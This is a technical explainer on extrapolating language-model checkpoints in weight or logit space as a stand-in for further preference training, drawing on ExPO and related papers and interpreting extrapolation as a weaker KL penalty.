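# When extrapolating a fine-tuning trajectory can stand in for further alignment training

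## Checkpoints, preference training and the extrapolation formula

Weight-space extrapolation makes a new language model from two saved copies of an existing one, without further training. A developer takes one copy from before a stretch of training and one from after it, measures how much each of the model's weights (its internal numbers) changed, and moves each weight further in the same direction. On several tests, mostly of chat quality and mathematics, the result scores about as well as a model that was trained for longer, and occasionally better. Alignment training, which is meant to make a model helpful, honest and unwilling to assist with harm, is expensive, so a cheaper replacement for part of it would be useful. Whether extrapolation can be that replacement depends partly on how training changed the model and partly on what we count as a replacement.

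### What a checkpoint contains

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, written together as θ. The function takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would fit next. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If there are only two tokens and one has a logit 2 higher than the other, it gets a probability of about 88 per cent. The software draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

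Training adjusts the weights in many small steps. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one of those steps. Two checkpoints from the same run have the same layout, so a program can subtract one from the other weight by weight. Extrapolation requires only that this subtraction be possible.

A model is first pretrained on huge amounts of text, which teaches it to continue a document but not to hold a conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, gives an example. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, was given the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to discuss executive orders, gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences.

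Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first of those later stages. Developers collect prompts with good example answers and train the model to imitate them by lowering −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the example answer y after the prompt x. The model learns the question-and-answer format this way, but the data contains only answers to copy, with none marked as better than another or as one to avoid.

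### How preference training changes a model

Preference training supplies that comparison. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method later work followed, Lambert gives figures of about 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

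A reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and a language model that chases its score without limit can end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. So the usual objective has a brake in it. Training looks for the model π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The first term is the average reward r over prompts x and the answers y that the model writes. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, normally the model as it was when the preference training began. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ: the sum over all outcomes of P · log(P/Q), which is zero only when P and Q are the same. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. (The problem has an exact solution on paper, which matters later for extrapolating log-probabilities.)

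For example, suppose the reference model splits its next token evenly between "yes" and "no", and training would shift the probabilities to 90% "yes" and 10% "no". The divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. With β = 0.1, the shift improves the training objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.037. With β = 1, the reward would have to rise by more than 0.37. A larger β therefore keeps the trained model closer to the reference model.

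Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. As *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) sets it out, DPO works from a fixed collection of prompts, each with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. For each answer one takes the log of the ratio between its probability under the model in training and its probability under the reference model. Training then widens the gap between the two logs:

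Δ = log[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − log[ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ]

β appears here too, as a multiplier on Δ inside the loss, and it again plays the part of the KL penalty's strength.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or running code against tests. According to *RLSR* (2025), RLHF and RLVR share the KL-penalised objective above and differ only in where the reward comes from. According to *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), the reference model is typically the model before RLVR training.

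The common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the current model writes a group of answers and the checker scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one answer out of four is right, with scores 1, 0, 0 and 0, the right answer gets +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58 each. Every token in an answer receives that answer's number, so GRPO makes all the tokens of the right answer more likely and all the tokens of the wrong ones less likely, including those in any sensible steps. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability. Unlike DPO, GRPO keeps drawing fresh answers from the model as it changes. It often includes a KL term, though *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues,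 2026) analyses a version without one.

Lambert prints two answers from Tülu 3 70B to a question about what RLHF is, one from after SFT and one from after a further round of DPO. The information is much the same, but the SFT model wrote four paragraphs of prose, while the DPO model wrote a longer answer with numbered lists and bold headings. The change in weights between the two checkpoints includes the changes in formatting and length along with any improvement in substance, and extrapolation cannot separate them.

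### Going past the later checkpoint

Call the weights of the earlier checkpoint θ0 and those of the later one θ1. The difference Δθ = θ1 − θ0 is the displacement. Extrapolation makes a new set of weights

θ2 = θ1 + αΔθ

where α, the extrapolation coefficient, says how far past the later checkpoint to go, in units of the displacement. At α = 0 nothing changes. At α = 0.5 every weight moves half as far again as training moved it. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, applied this formula under the name ExPO, with an SFT model as θ0 and the same model after DPO or RLHF as θ1.

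Interpolation, the better-known operation, picks a point between two models, (1 − γ)θ0 + γθ1, with γ between 0 and 1. People use it to blend the strengths of models that share an ancestor. *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies merging of the kind usually done with an ordinary instruction-following model and one trained for long reasoning. Zheng and colleagues observed that a blend of an SFT model and its preference-trained successor usually scores somewhere between the two. They then supposed that the preference-trained model is itself a blend of the SFT model and a better model that nobody has trained, so that θ1 = (1 − γ)θ0 + γθ2. Solving for θ2 gives the extrapolation formula with α = 1/γ − 1. If the trained model lies two thirds of the way to the better one, α is 0.5.

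The algebra is sound, but it does not show that the better model exists. An interpolated model lies between two models that a developer can test, whereas an extrapolated model has a tested model on only one side. The further out the extrapolated model lies, the less a developer can infer about it from those tests.

There is a second way to read α, as a number of training steps. Suppose the weights move at a constant velocity v, the same change at every step. Between a checkpoint at step t0 and one at step t1 they cover Δθ = v · (t1 − t0). To get from t1 to a later step t' they would have to cover another v · (t' − t1). Dividing the second distance by the first gives

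α = (t' − t1) / (t1 − t0)

If a weight is 0.200 at step 0 and 0.206 at step 300, its displacement is 0.006. Predicting its value at step 900 requires α = (900 − 300)/300 = 2, which gives 0.206 + 2 × 0.006 = 0.218. If the weight keeps moving at 0.00002 per step, training would also bring it to 0.218. If it slows to half that speed after step 300, training would bring it only to 0.212, but the formula would still give 0.218, an overshoot of 0.006, which is as large as the original displacement.

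Papers measure extrapolation from different starting points. Wang and colleagues use the ratio (t' − t0)/(t1 − t0), which starts from the earlier checkpoint and equals 1 + α, so their ratio of 3 is an α of 2. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a parameter λ that also equals 1 + α. The value of α translates into training steps only when both checkpoints come from one run and the weights keep changing at the same pace. With an SFT model and a downloaded DPO model, α = 0.5 is a distance in weight space, and calling it "50 per cent more training" is a guess about how the run would have continued.

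Liu and colleagues apply their λ to logits, not weights. This variant, called output-space extrapolation, runs both models on the same text and samples the next token from the softmax of h1 + α(h1 − h0), where h0 and h1 are the two models' logits for that token. The formula has the same form, but it generates text without producing a new set of weights. Generation takes twice the memory and time because both models have to run for every token. The two variants can give different results because a model's logits are not a linear function of its weights.

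### Why anyone would want this

Extrapolation is attractive mainly because it takes far fewer resources than further training. Extrapolating in weight space takes one subtraction, one multiplication and one addition per weight. By Lambert's figures, the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, and the same stage of the open model Olmo 3.1 Think 32B used 200 GPUs for four weeks. RLHF also needs people to compare answers, and Lambert puts data budgets for it on the order of $100,000 to $1 million.

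Choosing α takes a little more computation, because it requires trying several values and scoring the results. For a model with 7 billion weights, Zheng and colleagues did this on one graphics card with 24 GB of memory, whereas DPO training at that size commonly takes four or eight cards with 80 GB each. They scored the candidates with an existing reward model. The method therefore needs no new labels, but it does need a measure of quality, and any faults in that measure can affect the choice of α.

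There was also a reason to expect that extrapolation might work. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the ExPO paper, starts from the observation that alignment training typically makes only small changes to the weights and adds no new knowledge. Most smooth functions are nearly linear over a short enough distance, which makes them easy to extrapolate.

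### Three things "standing in" can mean

The claim that an extrapolated model stands in for more training could mean any of three very different things.

The most demanding is *same weights*, which means that the extrapolated model has nearly the weights that longer training would have produced. Checking this requires doing the longer training and comparing the weights. The error should be judged against how far training moved the weights, not against their size. In the example above, the extrapolated value of 0.218 is within 3 per cent of the true 0.212, but training moved the weight by only 0.012, so the error is half the distance moved. When the weights match by this stricter measure, there is good reason to expect the two models to behave alike even on untested prompts.

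Two models have the *same behaviour* if they give nearly the same probabilities to the same answers. Their weights can still be quite different. For example, reordering a network's hidden units, and their connections to match, moves most of the numbers but doesn't change the output. Liu and colleagues test for something like this when they compare responses from an extrapolated model with responses from one retrained at the corresponding KL strength. Such a comparison covers only the prompts in it, and how far the result applies to other prompts is a matter of judgement.

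*Same score* is the weakest claim and the easiest to test. Two models that each get 70 questions right out of 100 may have failed on the same 30 or on entirely different ones, in which case one is right and the other wrong on 60 questions. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. Its method fits a line through many early checkpoints, keeps a single direction of movement for each block of weights and discards the rest, so it does not aim to reproduce the trained weights in full. One of the extrapolated models scored 71.6 per cent on the MATH benchmark, against 71.5 for the fully trained model. On AIME 2025, which is much harder, the extrapolated model scored 8.8 per cent and the fully trained one 4.6. AIME has only thirty problems, so this gap amounts to little more than one problem and is weak evidence, but the tie on MATH did not guarantee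 a tie elsewhere. An extrapolated model that outscores the fully trained one, as Zheng and colleagues report, is even clearer evidence of a difference, because it cannot be a close copy.

The claim a developer needs depends on what the extra training was for. A team that wants higher maths scores can reasonably settle for *same score*. But if a team ran its honesty and refusal tests on the longer-trained model and hopes to rely on those results for the extrapolated one, it needs at least *same behaviour* on the kinds of prompts in those tests.

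## Extrapolating past a preference-trained model

The main evidence that extrapolation works on preference-trained models comes from the ExPO experiments of Zheng and colleagues. In their most striking result, they cut a DPO run to a fifth of its normal length, which produced a weaker model than full training did. After extrapolation, that model got a higher score from an automatic judge than the fully trained model.

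### The first-order argument

The argument for expecting a better model further along the line uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point from its value and slopes there.

Let ω(θ) stand for how well a model with weights θ matches human preferences. Nobody can write ω down, but suppose it is smooth. Then, close to the SFT model,

ω(θ0 + γΔθ) ≈ ω(θ0) + γ ∇ω(θ0)·Δθ

Here ∇ω is the gradient, the list of rates at which ω changes with each weight, and the dot product adds up the effect of moving every weight by its share of the displacement. The SFT model is at γ = 0, the preference-trained model at γ = 1 and the extrapolated model at γ = 1 + α. Setting γ = 1 shows that the dot product is roughly ω(θ1) − ω(θ0), which is positive if the training helped at all. Putting that back into the formula gives

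ω(θ2) ≈ ω(θ1) + α[ω(θ1) − ω(θ0)]

By this formula, an α of 0.5 adds half as much improvement as training did. The formula also implies that improvement grows without limit as α increases, so it can hold only while the total change from θ0, (1 + α)Δθ, stays small.

Zheng and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the displacement is small enough. First, in zephyr-7b-dpo, an open model from Hugging Face, preference training moved the weights by 0.036 in Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared differences), whereas SFT had moved them by 0.988, about 27 times as far. Low learning rates, short runs and the KL penalty all help keep the displacement small. Second, when they interpolated the weights of several open models, reward-model scores rose steadily as γ went from 0 to 1.

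Neither the small change in weights nor the interpolation test settles the matter. A small change can have a large effect, and this one roughly doubled the model's win rate on a chat benchmark, from 8.7 to 17.3 per cent. The theory has to pass the interpolation test, but a curve that peaks at γ = 1.05 would pass it too.

### Where quality peaks along the line

Adding the second-order term shows why there should be a best α. Expanding around the later checkpoint this time gives

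ω(θ1 + αΔθ) ≈ ω(θ1) + aα − ½cα²

where a = ∇ω(θ1)·Δθ is the slope at the later checkpoint in the direction of the displacement. The number c measures how fast that slope falls. It equals −ΔθᵀHΔθ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of ω at θ1. Setting the derivative a − cα to zero puts the peak at

α* = a / c

provided that a and c are both positive. The improvement at the peak is a²/(2c), and at 2α* the improvement is back to zero. If a is negative, training has already passed the peak along this line and a blend of the two checkpoints would do better than either an extrapolated model or the later checkpoint.

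A developer could estimate a and c from three scores, one for each checkpoint and one for the model halfway between them. If these scores are s0, s1 and s½, the curve through them has a = 3s1 − 4s½ + s0 and c = −4(s1 − 2s½ + s0). For example, if s0 = 3.0, s½ = 3.8 and s1 = 4.4, then a is 1.0 and c is 0.8, so the predicted peak is at α = 1.25. If s½ were 3.75 instead, the peak would move to α = 3. An estimate that changes this much with a 0.05 difference in one score is of little use, which is a good reason to score several values of α instead.

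For each candidate α, Zheng and colleagues build the extrapolated model and have it answer 1,000 instructions held out from UltraFeedback, a dataset of instructions with answers that GPT-4 has rated. A separate reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, scores the answers, and they keep the α with the highest average score. For the DPO run cut to 20 per cent, they tried 2, 4, 1, 3 and 2.5, in that order, and kept 2.5. Each trial took about five minutes.

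The quadratic formula puts the break-even point at twice the best α, but in these searches it came sooner. The 20 per cent run peaked at α = 2.5, so it should have broken even at 5, but at 4 it already scored worse than with no extrapolation. The run cut to 40 per cent peaked at 0.5, so it should have broken even at 1, but it was already worse at 0.6. The second-order term therefore explains why a peak exists but greatly overstates how far past it extrapolation still helps.

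### The shortened DPO runs

The fully trained model here is zephyr-7b-dpo, which was trained for 478 steps on 61,000 UltraFeedback preference pairs. The main benchmark is AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4's. This gives a win rate, and the length-controlled version adjusts for the judge's bias toward longer answers. The SFT model's length-controlled win rate is 8.7 per cent.

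| Share of the full run | Reward-model score, before → after extrapolation | Length-controlled win rate, before → after | Chosen α | α implied by constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.13 → 4.79 | not reported | 25 | 19 |
| 10% | 3.59 → 5.82 | 10.4% → 16.3% | 8 | 9 |
| 20% | 4.37 → 6.08 | 12.9% → 21.3% | 2.5 | 4 |
| 40% | 5.30 → 5.80 | 14.6% → 16.6% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 5.66 → 5.81 | 17.3% → 20.2% | 0.3 | 0 |

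The reward-model scores are for the same 1,000 instructions that Zheng and colleagues used to choose α. The paper went through five versions between April 2024 and May 2025, and the 5 per cent run appears only in the 2024 version.

The 20 per cent run needed about 2.5 GPU-hours of training and half an hour of searching, about a quarter of the 12 GPU-hours for the full run, and its win rate was 4 points higher. After extrapolation, the 10 and 40 per cent runs both end slightly below the fully trained model, and it's hard to see why 20 per cent should be so much better than either. Some of the 20 per cent run's advantage may be luck, because a win rate near 20 per cent on 805 instructions has a standard error of up to about 1.4 points, and there was only one training run at each length.

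The last two columns of the table compare the best-scoring α with the α that would extend a short run to the length of the full one, assuming the weights moved by the same amount at every step. The two values are fairly close at 10 per cent but far apart at 20 and 40 per cent, where the best-scoring α extends the short run to well below the full run's length.

The reliability of the constant-velocity column depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Zheng and colleagues trained the short models separately, starting from the same SFT model and using random samples of the data. For the 100 per cent model, they used the one Hugging Face had published. According to the 2024 version, each model was trained for one pass through its data, with a learning rate that rose over the first tenth of the run and then fell along a cosine curve. So each short run apparently had its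 own complete schedule. Its average learning rate would then match the full run's, and 4 would be the right figure for the 20 per cent run.

Unlike a short run with its own schedule, a snapshot from a fifth of the way through the full run would include the fast early steps and miss the slow late ones. It would already have had about 30 per cent of the full run's summed learning rate. Constant velocity would then imply an α of about 2.4, or about 0.54 for a snapshot 40 per cent of the way through. Both are close to the chosen values of 2.5 and 0.5. That may be a coincidence, or the short runs may have followed the long run's schedule after all, so anyone repeating the experiment should record the schedule and measure the displacements directly.

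### Why a higher score is not evidence of a copy

The gap between win rates of 21.3 and 17.3 per cent suggests that the extrapolated model is not a close copy of the fully trained one, and the procedure does not aim to make it one. The search selects for a high score from RM-Mistral-7B, while DPO fits a fixed set of comparisons under a KL penalty, so the two can have different optima. Extrapolating from the fully trained model with α = 0.3 also improves it, so the end of the DPO run was not the best point by the reward model's measure.

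The runs are also evidence that training does not follow one straight line. Zheng and colleagues repeated the 20 per cent run with two passes through its data instead of one. The trained model's reward rose from 4.37 to 4.93, but the best extrapolated model's reward fell from 6.08 to 5.06. After three passes, even an α of 0.1 brought no improvement. If the extra passes had only moved the model further along the same line, a search from each run should have found the same best model. The extra training must therefore have changed the direction of the displacement as well as its length.

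Raising the learning rate had a similar effect. Doubling it raised the trained model's reward to 5.20 but lowered the best extrapolated model's to 5.54; quadrupling it gave 5.33 and 5.52. The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, mattered even more. With AdamW, the default, extrapolation raised the reward from 4.37 to 6.08. AdaGrad, which learns slowly, left the trained model at only 3.42 but allowed an α of 15, which brought the reward to 6.25. RMSprop produced the best trained model of the three, at 4.88, but the worst extrapolated one, at 5.08.

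Zheng and colleagues suggest that training with more passes or a higher learning rate picks up accidental features of the data, chiefly a preference for long answers, and that these make the direction worse for extrapolation. To test this, they put the training pairs with the largest length differences first. At 10 per cent of the steps, the model trained on the biased data scored higher before extrapolation (4.62 against 3.59) but much lower after it (4.69 against 5.82). A good score for the later checkpoint is therefore a poor guide to whether extending its weight change will help. The experiment doesn't prove that length bias explains the results with more passes and higher learning rates, because those runs also moved the weights further, which leaves less room to extrapolate before performance peaks.

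### Twelve finished models

A shortened run leaves obvious room for improvement, so a more practical test is whether extrapolation helps models that their developers considered finished. Zheng and colleagues tried it on twelve such models, with 1.8 to 70 billion weights. Besides AlpacaEval, they used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores answers in multi-turn conversations from 1 to 10. Some of the models had been trained with ordinary DPO on fixed data, and others with online RLHF or with iterative DPO, which collects new comparisons between rounds.

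| Model | Preference training | α | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zephyr-7b-alpha | DPO | 0.3 | 10.0% → 13.6% | 6.85 → 6.87 |
| zephyr-7b-beta | DPO | 0.1 | 13.2% → 14.0% | 7.02 → 7.06 |
| tulu2-7b | DPO | 0.5 | 10.2% → 11.7% | 6.35 → 6.38 |
| tulu2-13b | DPO | 0.5 | 15.5% → 17.6% | 7.00 → 7.26 |
| tulu2-70b | DPO | 0.5 | 21.2% → 25.7% | 7.79 → 8.03 |
| snorkel-7b-iter | Iterative DPO | 0.3 | 24.0% → 26.4% | 7.63 → 7.69 |
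| llama3-8b-iter | Iterative DPO | 0.3 | 36.0% → 37.8% | 8.08 → 8.45 |
| starling-7b-alpha | Online RLHF | 0.2 | 18.3% → 19.5% | 7.82 → 7.91 |
| starling-7b-beta | Online RLHF | 0.5 | 25.8% → 26.4% | 8.10 → 8.18 |
| internlm2-1.8b | Online RLHF | 0.5 | 4.0% → 4.3% | 5.17 → 5.26 |
| internlm2-7b | Online RLHF | 0.5 | 18.3% → 22.7% | 7.72 → 7.80 |
| internlm2-20b | Online RLHF | 0.5 | 24.9% → 27.2% | 8.13 → 8.26 |

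Every model improved on both benchmarks, and that consistency is more persuasive than any single result. The gains were modest, however. The length-controlled win rate rose by 0.3 to 4.5 points, with an average of about 2.1. A gain of 0.3 points is equivalent to two or three of the 805 comparisons. MT-Bench scores rose by 0.02 to 0.37, and eight of the twelve gains were below 0.1.

For seven of the models, the best α was 0.5, the largest value in the search, so a larger value may work better. Stopping the search at 0.5 was a sensible precaution, since the 40 per cent run had deteriorated abruptly at 0.6. The gains look bigger without the correction for length. For example, internlm2-20b gained 10.1 points in raw win rate but only 2.4 in length-controlled win rate.

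Extrapolation had mixed effects on other abilities. In the 2024 version of the paper, zephyr-7b-beta rose from 11.4 to 27.3 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with an α of only 0.1. This gain more likely comes from a change in how the model lays out its answers than from better arithmetic. The model with the largest gain on MT-Bench, llama3-8b-iter, fell from 67.3 to 59.6 per cent on GSM8K, a loss that chat scores alone would not have shown.

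Zheng and colleagues also applied the method to models trained with several other preference-training algorithms. The gains depended heavily on the algorithm and the starting model. With RRHF, which trains a model to rank answers by preference, the reward rose from 4.71 to 4.73 for a Mistral model and from 3.02 to 3.15 for a Llama 3 model. With SLiC-HF, a related method, the Mistral model's reward rose from 4.90 to 5.16.

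### Whether the search for α was fair

ExPO uses 1,000 extra instructions to choose α, which could give it an unfair advantage over the ordinary DPO models. In the 2024 version of the paper, Zheng and colleagues tested this by training the DPO models further on the same instructions, along with their preference labels, which ExPO never uses. For the 20 per cent model, the extra training raised the reward from 4.37 to 4.46, while extrapolation raised it to 6.08. For the fully trained model, the extra training lowered the reward from 5.66 to 5.64, while extrapolation raised it to 5.81.

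This shows that the extra instructions add little as training data, which is unsurprising because they amount to about eight training steps at the usual batch size of 128. ExPO gains a bigger advantage from the reward model, which is trained on a great many preference judgements. ExPO uses it to pick the best of several candidates, and the winner's reported score comes from the same reward model on the same instructions. A fairer comparison would be with a set of DPO runs with different learning rates, KL penalties or lengths, from which the same reward model also picked the winner. Some of the runs above come close to this. With a higher learning rate and no extrapolation, the 20 per cent run reached 5.33, which closes much of the gap to the full run but is still well below 6.08.

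The AlpacaEval results avoid only part of the problem. They use different instructions and a different judge, but that judge is a version of GPT-4, and GPT-4 also supplied the ratings in the training data. A preference shared by both would raise the scores without making the answers better for people.

### Which pairs of checkpoints work

The Taylor argument seems to require only that θ1 be somewhat better than θ0 and not too far from it, but the second condition rules out several kinds of model pairs. Zheng and colleagues found that extrapolation failed from a pretrained model through its SFT version, on pairs of separately trained models, and on pairs that came from different base models.

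Some algebra shows what goes wrong when neither model descends from the other. Suppose two developers fine-tune the same base model b, one moving the weights by d0 and the other by d1. The difference between their models is d1 − d0. Extrapolating from the first through the second with α = 0.5 gives

b + 1.5·d1 − 0.5·d0

This strengthens the second developer's training but also subtracts half of the first developer's, including anything useful in it. If the second model had started from the first, none of the first developer's training would be subtracted. If the two models have different bases, the difference between them also includes the gap between the bases. Preference training didn't produce that gap, so there is no reason to expect that extending it would help. A better score for the later model isn't enough, because the displacement has to come from the training whose effect the developer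 wants to increase.

The pretrained model and its SFT version do have the right ancestry, but SFT moves the weights much further and teaches a new format as well as new preferences. This failure is not universal. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Merging*, fine-tuned four base models on 52,000 GPT-4 answers and extrapolated from the base through two SFT checkpoints of each, with α between 0.1 and 0.5. Seven of the eight extrapolated models had a higher average over five benchmarks than the SFT checkpoint they came from. (The printed average for one SFT checkpoint, 45.53, should be 48.53 by its own five scores; with the correction, that checkpoint is the one that got slightly worse.)

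The average gains were at most 3.3 points and came from a few large jumps. One Qwen2-7B model went from 41.6 to 58.3 per cent on GSM8K, while its scores on two Chinese knowledge tests slipped. Lin and colleagues also chose α on the same benchmarks that they reported, which inflates the best results. Still, given these results, a flat rule against extrapolating from a base model is too strong. A light round of SFT may change the weights little enough to leave room for a small extrapolation.

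Extrapolation can fail even with the right kind of pair. The shortened DPO run with three passes through its data started from the right SFT model but gained nothing from extrapolation. Zheng and colleagues suspect that its displacement was too long for the first-order argument to hold. The training may already have reached the peak along its own line, which is the case a ≤ 0 in the quadratic formula.

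### Later variants

Several later methods build on the same idea but change the procedure too much to count as replications of the ExPO experiments. *PEO* (Liu, 2025) trains one model with DPO for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, blends the two, and then adds further multiples of both displacements. It replaces the single α with two coefficients, so a developer can push harder on one quality than the other.

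The reported gains are much larger than ExPO's. For Llama 3 8B on one set of test questions, DPO on both qualities together gave a helpfulness reward of 4.6, and the extrapolated model reached 11.6. The harm score, for which lower is better, improved from −9.8 to −11.2. On a second set, the reward again more than doubled, but the harm score got slightly worse, from −15.4 to −15.0. The scores come from the reward and cost models that accompany the training dataset. Since no trained model in the comparison had a reward near 11.6, an independent judge needs to evaluate the answers before anyone relies on that number.

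*EpiCoDe* (Tao, Hu et al., 2025) combines extrapolated weights with contrastive decoding, which picks each token by comparing two models' scores for it. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (Zhu, He et al., 2024) transfers the effect of alignment from a weaker model to a stronger one and reports that the effect can grow during the transfer. This method trains the stronger model, so it saves less computation than extrapolating weights, but the two models don't need matching weights.

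Calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, may be a reason to interpolate between checkpoints instead of extrapolating past them. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found that post-training severely damages calibration and that blending the weights from before and after it gives a better compromise. The best α may therefore be negative for a team that cares about calibration as well as accuracy. If the damage keeps growing past the later checkpoint, a positive α chosen for its chat score would make the model's confidence even less reliable, and a reward model that scores only answer quality would not detect this.

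## Extrapolating log-probabilities as a lower KL penalty

Extrapolating two models' log-probabilities has a guaranteed result in one special case. If the earlier model is the reference in a KL-penalised objective and the later model is the exact optimum of that objective, then the extrapolated model is the exact optimum for a weaker penalty. Extrapolating the models' weights isn't guaranteed to produce a better model.

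### The exact case

Take a single prompt. Let π0(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to the answer y, and let r(y) be that answer's reward. The model that maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence is

π1(y) = π0(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π0(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log[π1(y)/π0(y)] + β log Z, and put that into the objective. For any model π, the objective becomes

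β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π1)

The first term is the same for every π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π1, so π1 maximizes the objective.

Training to the optimum therefore adds r(y)/β to each answer's log-probability, plus a constant that is the same for all answers. Extrapolating by α adds α times as much again:

log π2(y) = log π0(y) + (1 + α) · r(y)/β + constant

This is the same formula with β/(1 + α) in place of β. An α of 1 halves the penalty, and an α of 3 cuts it to a quarter.

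For example, suppose the reference model gives equal probability to two answers with rewards 1 and 0, and β is 1. Training to the optimum gives the better answer a probability of e/(e + 1), or 73 per cent. Extrapolating with α = 1 raises that to e²/(e² + 1), or 88 per cent, the same probability that retraining with β = 0.5 would produce.

### When the identity holds

Extrapolating log-probabilities is equivalent to lowering the KL penalty only if the later model has reached its optimum and the reward stays the same. The probabilities must also be for whole answers, normalised over everything the model could write, and nobody can compute that sum for a real language model. Finally, the training must include a KL penalty. The version of GRPO that Wang and colleagues analyse has no KL term, so its β is already zero and can't be lowered.

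Any two models meet the first requirement for *some* reward, namely β log[π1(y)/π0(y)], as long as neither gives an answer zero probability. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, use this result to justify extrapolating from models that were never trained with reinforcement learning. But the extrapolated log-probabilities are always optimal for the reward implied by the two models, which may not be the reward the developers intended. If training happened to double the odds of a bulleted answer over an equally good plain one, extrapolating with an α of 1 would quadruple the original odds.

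*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the difference between the two models' log-probabilities depends on the reward divided by β, the strength of the original penalty, so neither the reward nor β can be recovered from the models alone. Someone who downloads the two checkpoints can still halve the penalty without knowing what it was.

### Weaker penalty or longer run

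Once a model reaches its optimum for a given β, more training with that β doesn't change it, but extrapolation still does. Extrapolating from that point is therefore like retraining with a weaker KL penalty rather than continuing the same run for longer.

This may explain why ExPO with α = 0.3 improved the fully trained DPO model, even though its planned training was already complete. The explanation depends on two doubtful assumptions, that the run had converged and that extrapolating weights has the same effect as extrapolating log-probabilities. If both held, the KL penalty was about 30 per cent too strong to get the best scores from the reward model that Zheng and colleagues used to choose α.

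Before the optimum, the two readings overlap. KL-regularised mirror ascent, an idealised training algorithm, shows how. At each step it improves a linear approximation of the objective while paying a cost, set by the step size η, for moving away from the current model. The next model is

π_{t+1} ∝ π0^(ηβ) · π_t^(1 − ηβ) · e^(ηr)

Here ∝ means "equal after normalisation". *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) builds on updates of this kind, which mix the current model with a fixed reference before improving it.

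Now follow one answer's log-ratio, log[π_t(y)/π0(y)]. Each step multiplies it by 1 − ηβ and adds ηr(y). It starts at zero, so after t steps it equals

(r(y)/β) · (1 − (1 − ηβ)^t)

plus a constant shared by all answers. With ηβ between 0 and 1, the log-ratios always keep the same proportions to one another, so the path from the starting model to the optimum is straight. The speed, however, falls by a factor of 1 − ηβ at every step.

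In the earlier example of two answers with rewards 1 and 0, with β = 1 and η = 0.1, mirror ascent raises the probability of the better answer from 50 per cent to 65.7 per cent after 10 steps and 70.6 per cent after 20, converging to the optimum of 73.1 per cent. A constant-velocity forecast from steps 0 and 10 uses α = 1 to predict step 20, and gives 78.6 per cent. The forecast moves in the right direction but overshoots the optimum. The correct α for step 20 is 0.35. An α of 0.54 reaches the optimum, and any larger value has the same effect as a weaker penalty.

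The amount of further training that extrapolation can imitate also shrinks as the run goes on. In this example, the α that reaches the optimum falls from 0.54 at step 10 to 0.14 at step 20 and 0.005 at step 50. Li, Yavuz and Joty (2026), in *RISE*, found a similar pattern when they extrapolated the weights of a small Qwen3 model from the start of a GRPO run through its later checkpoints. On the AIME 2024 problems, α = 1 raised the score by 7.3 points at step 50 but lowered it by 15 points at step 100. By step 200, even α = 0.5 lowered it by 7.7 points. The displacement from the starting weights also grew during the run, so the approach to an optimum may not fully explain the pattern.

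*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies training in rounds, where each round takes the latest model as its new reference. If every round reaches its optimum, the model after t rounds is proportional to π0 · e^(tr/β), where π0 is the original model, r is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Doubling the number of rounds therefore has the same effect as halving the penalty. Because the reference moves with the model, the log-ratios to π0 grow by the same amount each round, so a constant-velocity forecast gets both the direction and the distance right.

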